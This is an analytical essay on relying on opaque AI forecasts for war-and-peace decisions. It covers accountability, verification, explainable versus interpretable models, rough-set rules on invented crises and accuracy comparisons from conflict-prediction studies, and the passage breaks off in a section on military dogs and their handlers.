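# Opaque AI predictions in strategic decisions: accountability and what verification would require

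## What it means for a prediction to be opaque, verified and answered for

Governments and armed forces use machine learning to forecast conflicts, assess threats and compare plans for military campaigns. This software is a type of decision support system, a program that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends action, while a person formally decides. Many of the newer systems contain deep neural networks, and neither their users nor their builders can fully explain how a given input led to a given output. Such a system is called opaque, or a black box. Opacity makes it hard for officials to check whether they should rely on a machine prediction, meaning a model's output about something not yet known. It also makes it hard for them to justify their actions if they rely on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

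Suppose a government's forecasting model gives a 70% probability that a rival state will attack within 30 days. The defence minister could call up reserves, but that would take weeks, and the rival would see it and might respond in kind. A strike on the rival's forces would start the war the minister wants to avoid, while waiting could mean losing the opening battle. Each option is a strategic decision, meaning a choice about war, peace, deterrence or a whole campaign rather than a single engagement. The scenario is not far-fetched. The United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, a 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, contrasts a system that reports only a 70% likelihood of conflict with one that also shows why, and where the evidence is weakest.

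### How a network arrives at 70%

A neural network is a long calculation. Suppose the warning model takes in 200 numbers each day: railway wagons near the border, the volume of military radio traffic, the rival's currency reserves, the share of hostile words in its leaders' speeches, and so on. These numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and then bends the result in some fixed way, for instance by replacing any negative total with zero. In symbols, the value of a unit is

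h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the bend. The next layer does the same to the results of the first. A network with more than one of these intermediate, or "hidden", layers counts as deep. At the end a single unit adds up whatever reaches it into a total, z, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0.85 comes out as 0.70.

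Developers start with random weights, feed in past cases, and measure how far each output is from what happened. A procedure called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each weight would have raised or lowered the error, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After many rounds the errors shrink, and the developers have a set of weights that fits the past cases, though nobody has chosen those weights or written down a rule about railway wagons.

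With two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, this fairly small model would have about 1.2 million weights, whereas large language models have billions. Anyone with access can print all the weights and, with enough patience, redo the whole calculation by hand, but that doesn't do much to explain the forecast. In a simple formula with five inputs and no hidden layers, the weight on radio traffic shows how a rise in traffic moves the forecast, whatever the values of the other inputs. In the deep network, that effect has no single value. More radio traffic may raise the output while wagons are moving and lower it while they stand still, because the other inputs affect which units are at zero, and those units pass nothing on. The effect also runs through a thousand units at once, most of which may not correspond to any concept an analyst would use.

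Even a perfect trace of the arithmetic would not give the reasons for a prediction. Vincent Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that people worry about opacity because they have a practice of justifying decisions to one another. Someone who asks why they were refused a credit card wants reasons, and a list of causes doesn't provide them. The printout of 1.2 million weights explains the 70% in roughly the way a complete map of a general's neurons would explain an order. The minister hopes for a reason more like "the rival has moved blood supplies to the front, which it did not do in its last three exercises".

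### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 classification distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical skill, and the opacity that comes with scale and learned structure, where a model calculates in a way that human reasoning cannot follow. A clearance or a court order can lift secrecy, and a minister who cannot read code can hire a statistician who can. Neither step does much to explain a model with 1.2 million learned weights, because even a highly trained developer with full access cannot follow its calculations.

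In a defence ministry, these sources of opacity tend to occur together. The vendor guards the model as a trade secret, the state classifies the data, the minister is trained in law rather than machine learning, and the network would be hard to follow even for an expert with full access. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of state secrecy and machine opacity a "double black box".

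Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when somebody could understand it but currently doesn't, because the user lacks the training or there are too many connections for one person to go through. Fast retraining makes this worse, since developers may retrain a model within weeks, before reviewers have finished with the old one. A system is opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera write that this can happen, for example, when nobody has yet worked out the mathematics, when people cannot identify what a layer means, or when a program rewrites itself while running. They conclude that virtually all machine learning systems with large training sets are opaque in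 both ways.

"In principle" may be too strong for some of these, since somebody may yet work out the missing mathematics, and a log could record how a program altered itself. Vincent Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases where expert analysts cannot possibly know what a system might do, and cites an older definition on which a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. That relative definition seems safer here. Whether an explanation is impossible or ten years off hardly matters to a minister with 30 days, but it matters a great deal to an official deciding what research to fund.

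Understanding a system is also different from being able to predict what it will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities of military AI. Predictability concerns whether a system does what people expect, and understandability concerns whether it does so for reasons people can follow. A system can have one without the other, just as a handler can know very well how a sniffer dog will behave beside a suitcase of explosives without knowing how the dog's nose works.

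### Which parts of accountability fail

In everyday politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good. In 2007, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* proposed a narrower definition that lets an observer check whether accountability is present. A decision-maker is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but the possibility of some consequence is essential for Bovens, because without it the official is only passing on information.

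Transparency does not meet this definition, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to examine it. A government that published all 1.2 million weights of its warning model would be no more accountable than before.

Suppose the minister acts on the 70% figure and orders a strike, and afterwards no evidence turns up that the rival was preparing an attack. The minister must explain the decision to a parliamentary committee. The minister can describe when the figure arrived and what advice came with it, and can cite the model's output as the reason an attack seemed likely. But neither the minister nor anyone else the committee might summon, including the developers, can explain why the output was 70%, so the committee cannot take its questions any further.

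The committee also has trouble judging the minister's conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality. The committee cannot assign causality because it cannot distinguish two explanations from outside. The minister may have relied on sound evidence and had bad luck, or the network's weights may have given wagons left at the border by a rail strike the same effect as a mobilisation. The committee can still impose consequences, such as ending the minister's career, but it would then be punishing the result, whereas Bovens's definition concerns conduct. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody seems to be a fair target for blame.

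Human advisers are opaque too. Ministers have always acted on the hunches of experienced analysts, and Vincent Müller concedes that people are not very good at explaining themselves. He also cites an argument that critics hold machines to a double standard, and the comparison has some merit. But a committee can summon an analyst, compare her testimony with what she wrote last year, and make her uncomfortable, none of which it can do with a network. The network's advantage over the analyst is that the committee can run it again with one input altered and see what changes.

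Marwala's essay for the United Nations University goes further and holds that nobody can challenge, audit or own a score that they cannot interrogate. This is an overstatement about auditing, because an auditor can compare a model's past scores with what later happened without knowing how the model produced them. This comparison tells the auditor about the system as a whole, which is one of several things people mean by verification.

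### Verifying a system, a prediction and a decision

Here, to verify means to check with evidence that a prediction, or the system behind it, deserves the reliance people place on it. Officials use the word for tasks that happen at different times and need different evidence.

Verifying a system means finding out how it performs over many cases. Engineers compare its outputs with known outcomes, feed it damaged or unusual data, and note where it fails. They can do this before anyone uses the system and should continue afterwards. Verifying one prediction before acting on it is narrower and more urgent. It means judging whether a particular estimate, such as 70%, is credible given the inputs and circumstances that morning. An analyst might check whether a satellite feed has dropped out, whether the present crisis resembles anything in the training data, or whether an agent in the rival's capital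 has heard the same thing. Reconstructing a decision afterwards means establishing which version of the model ran, what data it used, what the screen showed, who saw it and who signed off.

Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. A system that is right nine times in ten may be wrong today, and no one can tell from its record when it will be wrong. A complete log may prove that the minister relied on a worthless prediction. Opacity most hinders the checking of a single prediction, because the natural way to check a claim is to look at its grounds. General testing needs only inputs and outputs, and keeping a log needs only discipline, so both can be done with a black box.

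An incident from the spring of 2026 shows why that check matters. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes a report prepared with the help of AI and an analyst who misidentified the cargo, and notes that CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources. The last two accounts differ on whether the model or the analyst made the mistake, and only a record of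 what the analyst typed and what the model returned could settle it. Somebody could eventually find out what the cargo was, but a forecast of next month's attack offers nothing comparable to inspect.

### What sets strategic decisions apart

Much of the debate about military AI concerns identifying single targets, where a human check can work rather well. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and catches the error. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the system erred, because the video shows that the person is unarmed. The minister's warning, by contrast, is about a choice that the rival's leaders may not have made yet. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate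 models and direct observations are lacking. It treats uncertainty about what an enemy will do as impossible to remove entirely.

Past cases are also few. Dennis Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War* that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, that a war contains one such decision but many decisions to use force, and that old data may not fit the new situation. Even the users are too few for ordinary testing, since a software company can try two versions of a screen on thousands of customers, while a country has only a handful of people at the top. *Integrators at War* also compares such systems with military ciphers. The owner of a cipher can find out that it has failed, because the enemy reads the message and acts on it, but when a government strikes first on a warning, nobody can observe what the rival would have done otherwise.

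A rival also has an interest in the output and can manipulate the data behind it. If the rival learns that the model counts railway wagons, it can send empty ones to the border or move its troops by road. This tactic is old. Müller and colleagues retell an episode from 1942, when American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese signals stood for Midway. The Americans broadcast a fake message about a water shortage on the island, and the Japanese then reported that AF was running low on water. The Japanese listeners had done their job accurately, but the Americans had planted the data. A model that takes in intercepted messages can be manipulated in the same way, and if the model is opaque, it is harder to notice which planted item changed the result.

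Time pressure, high stakes and secrecy make all this harder. A dispute can escalate within hours, so the minister may have to choose before an independent review is possible. A retailer can respond to a failed sales forecast by ordering less stock next quarter, but a government cannot undo an invasion. The people best placed to find a flaw, such as outside researchers or allied services, are often not allowed to see the data or even know that the model exists.

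### The systems now in use

Müller and colleagues sort military uses of AI by whose work the software takes over. Low-level uses do a junior analyst's job, such as spotting vehicles in a photograph. Medium-level uses look for patterns in movements or communications. High-level uses draw on a broad range of data to produce likely scenarios, sometimes with recommended actions, which is ordinarily senior staff's work. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) likewise places early warning, simulation and comparing possible courses of action at the strategic level.

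Conflict forecasting is the most public of these. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, a machine learning system that produces monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. One of its forecasts for 2026 put battle deaths in Ukraine at roughly 28,300. ACLED, which supplies conflict data to the Dutch foreign ministry, reports in *Enhancing early warning capabilities at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs* that the ministry uses such data for early warning and forecasting. A forecast of a country's battle deaths over a year is much less specific than a forecast that a named government will attack by a certain date.

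Thunderforge is a Pentagon planning project at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises AI agents that assist planning staff as part of the project.

Palantir's Maven Smart System does work that is partly targeting and partly strategy. It merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the campaign's first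 24 hours. Each target is a matter of identification, but ranking a thousand of them comes close to writing a campaign plan, and looking at one photograph will not show whether the ranking is sensible.

Kane and Chaudhry add that Pentagon strategy since January 2026 has required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, while its capacity to evaluate them has not kept pace. This speed makes the models opaque in practice, because a successor may arrive before anyone has finished examining the model in use.

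Some military forecasts are much easier to check than a minister's warning of war, which might be tested only once in a career. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks*, describes a Ukrainian-NATO model that uses past attacks and weather to forecast the types of drone Russia will use along the front, and where and when it will attack. Because attacks are frequent, the model's developers can repeatedly compare its forecasts with what happened.

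### What the minister would need to know

Before acting on the 70%, the minister would have reason to ask at least the following.

- What counts as an attack? Would a border raid or a cyberattack make the forecast come true?
- How often do attacks of this sort happen at all, and how often did one follow when the model gave 70% before?
- What was the figure last week, and which inputs moved it?
- Could the rival have staged or planted any of those inputs?
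- Does the present situation resemble anything in the training data?
- If the screen shows an explanation beside the number, does it report what in fact produced the number?
- Do other sources or other models agree, and are they drawing on the same data?
- Has anyone with the authority to reject the warning really examined it on its way up?
- Does the forecast assume that the government does nothing, and what happens to it if the reserves are already on the move?
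- What record will exist for the people who later have to judge the decision?

People who study such decisions disagree about which of these answers a government can do without. Some hold that people must be able to see a model's reasons before anyone relies on it for a choice this grave. This view favours interpretable models, whose structure is simple enough for a person to follow. Others reply that people sensibly trust many things they cannot explain, and that rigorous testing can replace reasons. Another group relies on institutions and wants records of what the system and the officials did, and overseers with the power to ask about it. Some would bar opaque predictions from certain decisions, however well the model has done in tests.

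## The view that a model must be able to show its reasons

People who want to see a model's reasons before they rely on it point out that the minister must weigh the 70% figure against a reassuring report from the embassy, defend it to a sceptical chief of staff, and answer for whatever follows. In his essay for the United Nations University, Marwala argues that a number without reasons is inadequate for this. He calls the habit of deferring to such numbers "algorithmic superstition", and holds that officials who act on outputs they do not understand are outsourcing their judgement.

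A good argument for this view is that people need a model's reasons in order to combine its forecast with what they already know. Suppose a railway specialist in the ministry has heard that a strike has stranded hundreds of wagons at the border. If the model shows that wagons account for most of the warning, she can tell the minister that the warning is much too high. If it gives only a figure of 70%, she can't tell whether to adjust it, because the model may give the wagons great weight or none. It may also have already accounted for the strike using newspaper reports, in which case lowering the figure would count the strike twice. The same problem arises with the embassy's report. The minister is more or less left to accept the number whole or ignore it.

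Reasons also affect what the minister can answer for. A minister who accepted only a number has taken a position just on whether to trust the model, while one who accepted three stated grounds for expecting an attack has taken a position on each, and a committee can ask whether that was sensible.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, reach a similar view from the buyer's side in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. One of their examples is a planning method that tries a setting, observes the result and uses it to choose the next setting. The method usually assumes that small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the outcome. This may be false in a war, where losing one bridge can close a whole route. An officer who sees only the recommended plan doesn't know about the assumption, so can't ask whether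 it holds for the operation. Lindelauf and Meerveld want vendors to open their systems to trusted government partners, under strict contracts, while keeping them closed to the general market.

That would end the secrecy but leave the network as hard to follow as before. Lindelauf and Meerveld also concede that explanations often get worse when the data shift away from what the model was trained on. This could happen in a crisis unlike earlier ones, when the minister would most want an explanation.

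### The commander's duty to justify a judgement

The argument also has a legal form. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that humans must make this comparison, that technical indicators cannot replace it, and that commanders cannot transfer responsibility for it to a program. It takes this position in its own observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support that it commissioned from Holland Michel.

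Whoever reviews an attack asks whether the commander's judgement was reasonable, given the information available at the time. If that information was an output whose basis nobody can state, the reviewer has the same problem as the minister's committee. Miklai's *Black Box paradox* attributes this reasoning to the legal scholar Scott Sullivan, who argues that commanders who cannot reconstruct why a system picked a target cannot exercise the reasonable judgement that the law requires, and that nobody can properly assign responsibility afterwards. Nicholas Carroll, in a 2026 essay for the Australian defence website The Forge, extends the duty to give reasons beyond the courts, noting that Australian military ethics doctrine expects commanders to justify decisions to subordinates, peers and the public.

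The ICRC asks for less than Sullivan's argument might suggest. It wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" outputs, by which it means taking account of a system's abilities, limits and built-in assumptions in the circumstances at hand. It also wants users to have a second source to check against and enough time to think. It urges caution about tools that predict or recommend, but it does not require an explanation of what caused every output or tell armed forces to give up machine learning. An opaque system that identifies tanks might meet this standard, but one that forecasts a rival's intentions would have more trouble because nobody can check the forecast by taking another look.

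Most of this law concerns attacks within a war. The minister's choice to strike first falls under the separate law on when states may use force, and a government that claims self-defence must report its action to the UN Security Council. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before it is attacked. Those who think it may generally want evidence that an attack was imminent, and a network's 70% estimate would be weak evidence to give the Council on its own.

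### Explaining an opaque model or refusing to use one

People who hold this view disagree about what engineers should build. Some would keep the opaque model and add an explanation of each output, while others would not use an opaque model at all.

The best-known attempt to add explanations came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models that users could understand and trust to the right degree, without much loss of accuracy. It funded about a dozen research teams to develop tools for analysts who sort through images and other data, and ways to make the choices of autonomous systems understandable. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and his colleagues reported on the teams' tests with users. Users preferred systems that came with explanations, but the explanations improved their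 performance only if the task was hard enough, and could get in the way if they took a lot of effort to read. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong. The programme produced a collection of software and papers, but no method that suits every model and user. Miklai reports that DARPA and NATO have since moved away from explainability and towards performance, data integrity and auditing of the development process.

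LIME is a common tool for producing such explanations. To explain the minister's 70%, it would make several thousand slightly altered copies of the morning's set of 200 inputs, run each copy through the network and record the outputs. Then it would fit a short weighted sum to these results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The minister might read that wagons added 20 points and radio traffic 12. These figures describe the sum, which approximates the network near that morning's data, and engineers have to test whether the approximation is good.

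Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to this substitution in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

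Rudin also argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. When the data are meaningful quantities in columns, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models once somebody has prepared the data well. In her main example, from American criminal justice, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use. She also argues more generally that when many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Finding it may take a lot of work, and a vendor who can charge for a secret formula has little reason to do it.

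### Marwala's proposal on six invented crises

Marwala's proposal starts from models that people can read. It uses rough sets, a method the mathematician Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in the early 1980s for data that cannot classify every case with certainty. The table below lists six invented crises with two indicators each.

| Crisis | Reserves called up? | Blood supplies moved forward? | Attack within 30 days? |
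|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | yes | no | no |
| F | no | no | no |

Two crises are "indiscernible" if they have the same entry for every indicator. That sorts the six into three groups: A and B; C, D and E; and F on its own. Let X be the set of crises that ended in an attack, here A, B and C, and let [x] be the group that contains crisis x. Rough set theory then defines two approximations of X:

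lower approximation = {x : [x] ⊆ X}

upper approximation = {x : [x] ∩ X ≠ ∅}

The lower approximation includes only groups in which every crisis ended in an attack, so it contains A and B. This is the region of certain conflict. The upper approximation includes every group with at least one attack, so it contains A, B, C, D and E. F lies outside it, in the region of certain peace. C, D and E are in the upper approximation but not the lower one, so they form the boundary region, where the indicators are not enough to determine whether a crisis ends in an attack. One of the three did, so an analyst can assign that group a plausibility of 1/3.

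Each group gives a rule, and each rule comes with its evidence:

- If the rival has called up reserves and moved blood supplies forward, expect an attack. Evidence: A and B, with no exceptions.
- If the rival has called up reserves but not moved blood supplies, the outcome is undetermined, with plausibility 1/3. Evidence: C for, D and E against.
- If the rival has done neither, expect no attack. Evidence: F.

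This is the audit trail that Marwala has in mind. If the rival has called up its reserves but left the blood in its depots, the second rule applies, and the minister can send for the files on C, D and E. An analyst might notice that C is the only one of the three in which the rival also recalled its ambassador. Months later, a committee can go through the same steps and ask who entered "no" under blood supplies, and on what evidence. Marwala regards the boundary region as the model's most important output because it shows where officials should investigate further.

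An error in *Using Optimisation Techniques to Granulise Rough Set Partitions* (Crossingham, 2008), a master's dissertation that Marwala supervised, shows how easy rough set models are to check. Its worked example on HIV places one infected patient in the certain region. An uninfected patient has identical entries for all six indicators, so both patients belong in the boundary. A reader can find this mistake by comparing the entries by hand, but no one could find a mistake among 1.2 million weights that way.

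But "certain" is misleading, because it means only that the table contains no exception. The rule for certain peace is based on a single crisis. Adding indicators makes the problem worse. If the analyst adds a column for recalled ambassadors, C separates from D and E, the boundary region disappears, and the table yields a new "certain" rule based on C alone. Ten yes/no indicators allow 1,024 combinations, so a few dozen past crises would nearly all end up in groups of their own, and the method would classify nearly all of them as certain. The amount of uncertainty the minister sees therefore depends heavily on how coarsely the analyst chose to describe past crises.

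Yes-or-no answers are also crude, so fuzzy logic replaces them with degrees between 0 and 1. A rival that has called up 40,000 of its 100,000 reservists might count as "mobilised" to degree 0.4. This figure measures how well the word fits, not the probability of an attack. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) explains that the two methods complement each other, since rough sets deal with cases that look identical in the data and fuzzy sets deal with properties that come in degrees.

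### What readable models cost in accuracy

Marwala, his students and his co-authors spent years testing such methods on records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The data cover 27,737 cases, each a pair of countries in one year between 1946 and 1992. A dispute began in 892 of these cases. Seven variables describe each pair, including whether the two countries are allies, whether they share a border, how much they trade, and how democratic the less democratic one is.

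The usual measure in this work is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen dispute a higher score than a randomly chosen peaceful case. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, Habtemariam, Marwala and Lagazio (2007) compared two opaque models, a neural network and a support vector machine, which maps the cases into a space with many more dimensions and separates them there. They trained both on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases and tested them on the rest. In *A Computational Intelligence Approach to Modelling Interstate Conflict*, Tettey (2007) trained a neural network and a "neuro-fuzzy" model, which tunes its fuzzy rules from data. Crossingham used rough sets, dividing each continuous variable into four ranges.

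| Model | What a person can read | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | nothing directly | 0.84 |
| Neural network | nothing directly | 0.81 |
| Neuro-fuzzy, seven inputs | two rules, each ending in a long formula | 0.81 |
| Neuro-fuzzy, four inputs | two simpler rules | 0.74 |
| Rough sets, ranges of equal width | 123 rules in words | 0.77 |
| Rough sets, equal numbers of cases per range | 84 rules in words | 0.77 |
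| Rough sets, ranges tuned by a genetic algorithm | 422 rules in words | 0.96 |

The readable model's strong result in the last row did not come from a fair test. The tuning program tried different ranges, scored each attempt on the test cases and kept what worked, so those scores no longer measured how the model would do on new cases. The model's 422 rules also came from only about 1,250 training cases, or roughly three per rule.

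Tettey's results are more informative. With all seven inputs, the neuro-fuzzy model matched the neural network almost exactly, at 0.8135 against 0.8141. But hardly anyone could have read its two rules, so Tettey removed three inputs, and the AUC fell to 0.74. The dissertation calls this loss minimal, which seems generous, since the model now put about 26 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, up from 19. Even then, after the removal of one more input, the first rule was that if democracy is low, the alliance strong and the border shared, the score is

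0.390 − 0.387 × democracy − 0.919 × alliance − 0.795 × border

Tettey admits that this is less transparent than one would like. A minister would probably agree.

The plain rough sets score between four and seven points lower in AUC than the opaque models. This gap is only an approximate measure of the performance lost by using readable rules, because the researchers used different training and test samples. Marwala and the political scientist Monica Lagazio found the same pattern in their later book. In *Rough sets for modeling interstate conflict* (2011), rough sets were less accurate than the neuro-fuzzy model, but their rules were easier to read. In *Fuzzy sets for modeling interstate conflict* (2011), the neuro-fuzzy model did slightly worse than a support vector machine.

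Rudin expects simple models to do well on data like these, which consist of seven meaningful variables in columns. The loss of accuracy from using a simple model here is small but probably real. It may be partly due to the methods used, since none of these studies tried the short optimised rule lists that she recommends. Even with its extra accuracy, the support vector machine, the best of the opaque models, caught 295 of the 392 disputes in its test and raised 5,431 false alarms. Anyone using it would have had to sort through thousands of warnings, and knowing the reasons for them would have helped.

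In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) present a much more powerful model that they also describe as interpretable. It forecasts monthly deaths from conflict up to a year ahead, in 191 countries and in 13,110 grid squares about 50 kilometres across. In a test covering August 2024 to July 2025, its country-level forecasts explained 95.5% of the variation in deaths one month ahead and 89.7% twelve months ahead. Its root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 105 deaths at one month and 278 at twelve, compared with 282 and 505 for the VIEWS system. The grid squares were harder to forecast, and DynAttn explained 57.6% of the variation there on average, compared with 16.9% for VIEWS. Iacus and colleagues write that DynAttn had the lowest error at every horizon, but their results put VIEWS very slightly ahead on the grid at seven and eight months.

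The country model has 888,180 parameters, so nobody can follow its arithmetic. People can inspect its "gates", which are learned numbers that scale the influence of each of the 123 predictors and can shut a predictor out completely. Researchers can also raise one predictor by 10% and see how the forecast moves, or close its gate and see how much worse the forecasts become. The forecast for Ukraine responded most to life expectancy at birth, and those for Mexico and Rwanda responded most to the efficiency of industrial water use. Iacus and colleagues distinguish what helps a prediction from what causes a war, but a minister who asked for reasons and was told about industrial water use would not feel much better informed. By Rudin's standard, DynAttn is still an opaque model, although it comes with good tools for examining it.

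These results also don't show how much less accurate a truly simple model would have been. The most readable competitor was a linear model called DynENet, which broke down. It produced forecasts for only 103 to 112 of the 191 countries, depending on the horizon, and at seven months its error was a number with 54 digits. Beating it is therefore little evidence about how simple models that work would perform.

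### Images, text and new strategies

One objection to this view is that it works for seven columns of figures, but much of a defence ministry's information comes from satellite photographs and intercepted speech. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so nobody can write a useful rule about it. The ICRC accepts that rule-based tools are easier to understand but less useful for complex assessments with unknown variables that nobody can encode.

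In reply, Marwala proposes hybrids, in which a powerful model finds the risks and a readable one explains them. *Neuro-rough sets for modeling interstate conflict* (2011) offers some evidence that the two can be combined. It reports that a mixture of a neural network and rough sets was as accurate as the network and as transparent as the rough sets, though the same book's chapter on plain rough sets rates them as more transparent than the mixture. But if the readable model runs separately, Rudin's objection applies again. The minister would get a warning from one model and reasons from another, and when the two disagreed, the reasons would not explain the warning.

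It seems better to divide the work by stage. Networks could read the photographs and intercepts and fill in the table, such as by entering "yes" under blood supplies, and readable rules could then make the prediction from the table. The networks would still be opaque, but an analyst could check their entries against the photographs. The ministry would lose any pattern that has no column in the table, and it would need some way to record that a "yes" was uncertain.

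New strategies are harder to handle. The six-crisis table has no rule for a rival that moves blood supplies forward without calling up reserves, because this never happened, and a blank is less misleading than the number a network would still produce. But the table gives no such signal when a strategy is new only in something the table does not record. A rival that plans a surprise attack with its standing army, and leaves its reserves and blood supplies where they are, looks just like F, so the minister reads "expect no attack". Readable rules also help a rival who steals them work out what to hide. Miklai makes a similar point about disclosing how military models work.

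Israeli military intelligence relied on a rule of this kind in 1973. The rule was that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. It was short, and everyone concerned could state the reasons for it. Some junior officers argued that the build-up along the Suez Canal did not fit the rule, but their superiors kept to it until the final hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

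## The view that tested performance can take the place of reasons

In 1973 Israeli intelligence officers could explain their rule, but it was wrong. People who put testing first are familiar with this problem, because someone can know the reasons for a prediction without knowing how often such predictions come true. They would ask how a system has performed, under what conditions, and whether its users can tell when it is about to fail. If the answers are good enough, they think an official can rely on the system without following its reasoning, much as doctors prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it works.

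### Who an explanation is for

Rebera's co-author, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, had already made this case on his own in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He begins with weapons that contain little or no AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, which fly towards the signals that enemy radar gives off. The soldiers who launch these missiles need to know when they work and when they are likely to hit the wrong thing, and training can teach them that without turning them into engineers. Wood concludes that what users need is predictability.

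Opaque systems seem less predictable. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels, where nobody can say in advance exactly what it will do. Wood replies that nobody could say exactly what a soldier or a simple program with fixed rules would do either, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. It is more useful to ask whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle, such as a flooded passage. Opacity may make that harder, but Wood doubts that explanations would make it much easier.

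Wood's doubt about explanations comes from asking who would read them, and when. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads explanations during the mission. A list drawn up beforehand to cover every situation the weapon might encounter would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a person is supervising, a short explanation will probably leave out the subtle factors that mislead the system, while a full one takes time and technical training that a soldier in combat doesn't have. Some explanations are also bad. Wood borrows an example from Rudin in which an image classifier highlights the parts of a dog photograph that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the parts that count as evidence for "transverse flute", and the two highlighted images look almost the same.

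Wood also thinks that explanations can do harm. If a system's explanations are fluent, a commander may assume that anyone who reads them carefully can operate it, or that someone trained on one system can switch to another. Explainability then becomes a formality, and the armed forces neglect the training that would have made the system safe. Wood still wants designers and failure investigators to have explanations, because they have time, tools and a particular error to find.

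The argument is stronger for soldiers than for ministers. It depends largely on soldiers having no time to read explanations in combat, but the minister with a 30-day warning has staff who could spend a week on a long one. Wood also offers no experiment on overconfidence. In DARPA's trials, explanations helped users most when the system was wrong, which is when an overconfident user would be in most danger.

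Wood's main historical case is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He points out that the ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle, and he blames overconfidence in it, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The case is good evidence that using a system people could understand may still end in disaster, but it doesn't show that a crew with an opaque system would have done better.

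### Dogs and their handlers

Wood's model for working with an opaque system is the military dog. After long training together, a handler can usually predict what the dog will do and can often tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one for food that might be there and one for food that Buddy knows is there. When Wood notices the second kind, he has to put the leash on at once. He could write all this down for a stranger, but a stranger who read that the sniffing gets "faster and more frantic" would not know what to compare it with.

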